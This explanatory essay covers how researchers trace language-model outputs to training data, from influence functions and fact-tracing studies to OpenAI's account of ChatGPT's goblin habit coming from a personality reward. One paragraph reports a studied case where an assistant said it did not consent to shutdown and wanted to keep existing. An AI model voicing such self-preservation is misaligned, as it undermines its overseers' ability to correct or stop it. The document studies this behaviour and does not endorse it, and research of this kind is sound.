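The direct way to find out whether a document caused an output is to train the model again without it, as in the test for counterfactual memorisation. For a large model this is far too expensive to do even once per question. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result from the finished model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The estimate involves four steps:

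1. Choose a number *f* that describes the output, such as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "Inanna" after "The patron goddess of Uruk was".
2. Imagine giving one training document, *z*, slightly more weight. Training would then minimise the average error on all documents plus ε*L*(*z*), where *L*(*z*) is the error on that document and ε is the extra weight.
3. Work out how the parameters would shift. They would move in the direction that reduces *L*(*z*), but less where that would badly hurt the model's predictions on other documents.
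4. Work out how much this shift would change *f*.

Together, these steps give the influence of *z* on *f*:

*I*(*z*) = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

The gradients ∇*f* and ∇*L*(*z*) list how quickly *f* and the document's error change as each parameter changes. The Hessian, *H*, is a table of the average error's curvature as the parameters change, and it accounts for the resistance from other documents in step 3. If *I*(*z*) is positive, giving the document more weight should raise *f*.

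A toy example shows how good the estimate can be. Suppose a model has a single parameter, which is its guess for every number in its training data. It trains on ten numbers with an average of 5, and its error on each is half the squared difference, so its best guess is 5. Now suppose we add the number 16. The gradient of the new number's error is 5 − 16 = −11 and the curvature is 1, so the influence on the guess is 11. Each number has a weight of one tenth, so the estimate is that the guess will rise by 1.1, to 6.1. Training again on all eleven numbers gives 66/11, or 6. The estimate is slightly too high because the formula assumes that the effect is proportional to the weight.

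Large models need much rougher approximations, because with a billion parameters *H* would have a billion rows and a billion columns. Grosse and colleagues replaced it with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's table from two much smaller ones. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible error, but developers usually stop earlier. The method therefore estimates how the finished model would change if someone nudged it towards a document while keeping it close to its current behaviour. This isn't quite the same as how the model would have turned out if it had never seen the document.

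### What influence estimates have found

In one example, Grosse and colleagues traced an assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down and would prefer to continue existing. In an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential training passages merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal asks why its crew can't stay, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert. Neither passage contains the reply, so a text search for it would have missed both.

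Influence was spread over many passages, which suggests that the models' typical behaviour doesn't come from memorising a few texts. A passage had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. For the question about Uruk, a page that says "Inanna was the patron goddess of Uruk" would therefore contribute almost nothing, even though it states the answer.

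In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared influence with text search on 5,415 facts. They used a model with 8 billion parameters and searched all 365 million passages of its training text, where Grosse and colleagues had covered only a fraction of theirs. The text search method, BM25, put a passage stating the fact among its top ten for 84.5 per cent of the facts, while their influence method, TrackStar, did so for 51.5 per cent. They then trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage and measured how the probability of the right answer changed. It rose by an average of 2.11 percentage points for TrackStar's passages and 0.83 for BM25's.

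This test suits TrackStar, since both concern small changes to the finished model. It doesn't measure what the passages contributed when the model was first trained on them. But it shows that the text that best supports a statement isn't always the text that most affects whether the model produces it.

The 1,592 answers marked wrong are the most relevant to confabulation. Only 7.1 per cent of the most influential passages for these answers stated what the model had said, and in many of those cases the model's answer was correct. For example, it called Ricky Gervais an actor when the answer key listed only "comedian". A much larger share of the passages matched just part of the question or answer. False statements in the training text therefore seem to explain few of the errors, and the model was often guessing from partial information.

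Such guesses can also be right, in which case a fact-check would not catch them. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but the most influential training passage was about a different Alemayehu, a political science professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that when a model lacks information about a person, it may rely on associations between names and nationalities.

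### Testing the estimates

Different methods often identify different documents. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) ranked 100,000 documents by BM25 and by influence on the answers of a small OLMo model. On average, the two rankings shared 11 of their top 100 documents, whereas unrelated rankings would rarely share even one. With a cruder influence estimate that ignores the Hessian, they shared only one.

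Anders and colleagues used only 100,000 documents because the influence estimates for a single prompt took about an hour on 16 graphics processors. At that rate, one prompt would take more than three years for all 3.2 billion documents behind OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, even with the small model. They propose using text search to make a shortlist and ranking only the shortlisted documents by influence. This takes much less computing time, but it could leave out passages such as the one about Hal, which share few words with the answer.

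*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned models on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples and checked whether influence methods traced harmful answers to the harmful examples. With 20 harmful examples in about 250, the three methods did so at most 7.3 per cent of the time for a Llama 2 model. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of texts, succeeded 97.7 per cent of the time. However, the study assumes that the most similar examples are also the most influential, and the results on facts give reason to doubt that. The better test is to change the training data and retrain the model.

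Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, ran that test on abstention. They ranked the fine-tuning examples of four small open models by their estimated influence on whether the model declines unanswerable questions. In one example estimated to be helpful, the question was for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the answer explained that a fictional character has no number to give. In one estimated to be harmful, the answer to a muddled question about music was a confident comparison.

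The researchers then deleted 2.5 per cent of the examples or doubled their weight, and trained the models again. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of what the scores predicted. This is a serious problem, because the formula is meant to predict the effect of changing an example's weight. But when they kept the same questions and replaced the answers with abstentions, the models abstained more, and the effect was larger than when they rewrote random examples. The scores therefore did identify examples with unusual influence on the behaviour, even though they failed to predict the effect of removing them.

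A whole document is sometimes too large a unit. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Coalson and colleagues ranked documents by their influence on a small model's toxic language. Removing the top 10 per cent reduced toxicity by no more than a tenth. The high scores came partly from common words and from odd tokens in otherwise harmless text. When the researchers instead targeted about 2 per cent of the tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

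A list of influential documents is therefore best treated as a list of possible causes. Confirming them by retraining takes a lot of computation, even in research settings. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, needed about 5,700 hours of graphics-processor time for it. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim and ignore negative results from other methods.

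### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's account of why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins includes none of these methods. By counting and comparing, the company found what it reports as the main cause, the reward for the Nerdy personality. A search of the pretraining text would have returned many fairy tales but missed this cause, because the reward isn't a document.

The inquiry began in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 had become oddly overfamiliar in conversation. OpenAI checked the model for verbal habits, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had seen each a few times. It found a 52 per cent rise in "gremlin" as well as the 175 per cent rise in "goblin", so the increase was real and not just something staff had started to notice. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, though, and says the numbers didn't look especially alarming at the time.

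The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI compared the personalities that users could choose. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. This was evidence against an internet trend as the cause, but the difference could still have come from the Nerdy instructions, which asked for "playful use of language", from the kind of people who choose such a personality, or from training.

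OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures. Differences in subject matter can't explain this result, because OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks. But the answers may have differed in other ways. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with "bug" in otherwise identical answers would show whether the word itself raised the score, but OpenAI reports no such test.

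The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, so it didn't by itself explain the goblins elsewhere. Mentions of goblins rose in parallel in samples without those instructions, so the instructions alone couldn't be responsible. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread, which is the most likely explanation, although anything else in the same training run that favoured such words could also have raised the rates both with and without the instructions.

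The search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. By then the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy personality, which GPT-5.5 never had. The search supports OpenAI's idea of a feedback loop, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from reused answers.

The fall in goblin mentions after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality is weaker evidence than it seems that the reward caused them. Removing a setting that accounts for two thirds of the mentions should cut them by about two thirds, whatever role the reward played. The later fixes don't isolate the cause either, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data together. It also told Codex not to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession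 may be hilarious*. Matlin and colleagues point out that a successful change to training data doesn't prove the explanation that motivated it.

The investigation is still a good example of causal work, because each comparison ruled out an explanation that the previous one had left open. But only OpenAI has the usage records, reward scores and training data behind the account, and it decided which comparisons to publish. The account is slightly more credible because the company admits a mistake.

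### Who can trace what

How far someone can trace an output depends mostly on what they have access to.

| | User of a closed chatbot | Outside researcher with a fully open model | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual origin | Can check retrieved pages and search the web | Can search all the training text | Can search all the training text, including licensed and private data |
| Influence of the prompt | Can change the visible prompt and compare answers | Can also change the system prompt and internal activations | Can do the same, and knows the hidden instructions users receive |
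| Causes in training | Can't test them directly | Can estimate influence and retrain small models | Can also examine rewards and usage records, and retrain larger models |

Calling a model "open" often means only that its developer has released the parameters. A researcher can then study the model's activations but can't search its training text.

Users can test for some causes in the context themselves. While the Nerdy personality existed, anyone could have asked ChatGPT the same fifty questions with and without it and counted the mentions of goblins. OpenAI has also published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins in its instructions, so users can see what difference those lines make.

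Researchers have begun to automate such comparisons for closed models. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a method, tested on GPT-4o mini among others, that uses only a model's inputs and outputs to estimate how much each sentence of a prompt contributed to the answer. The method could help show that a chatbot took a claim from a document in its context, but it can't trace a claim to a training document.

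The main obstacle to tracing the textual origin of a closed model's output is access to the training text. Liu and colleagues note that OLMoTrace would work for any model if its provider has the full training text. A developer could let users search for matches without publishing the whole collection, though the results would expose some of its contents, including copyrighted or private text. Causal origin would still be much harder to establish, because even a developer with every record has to choose which changes to test and pay for the retraining.
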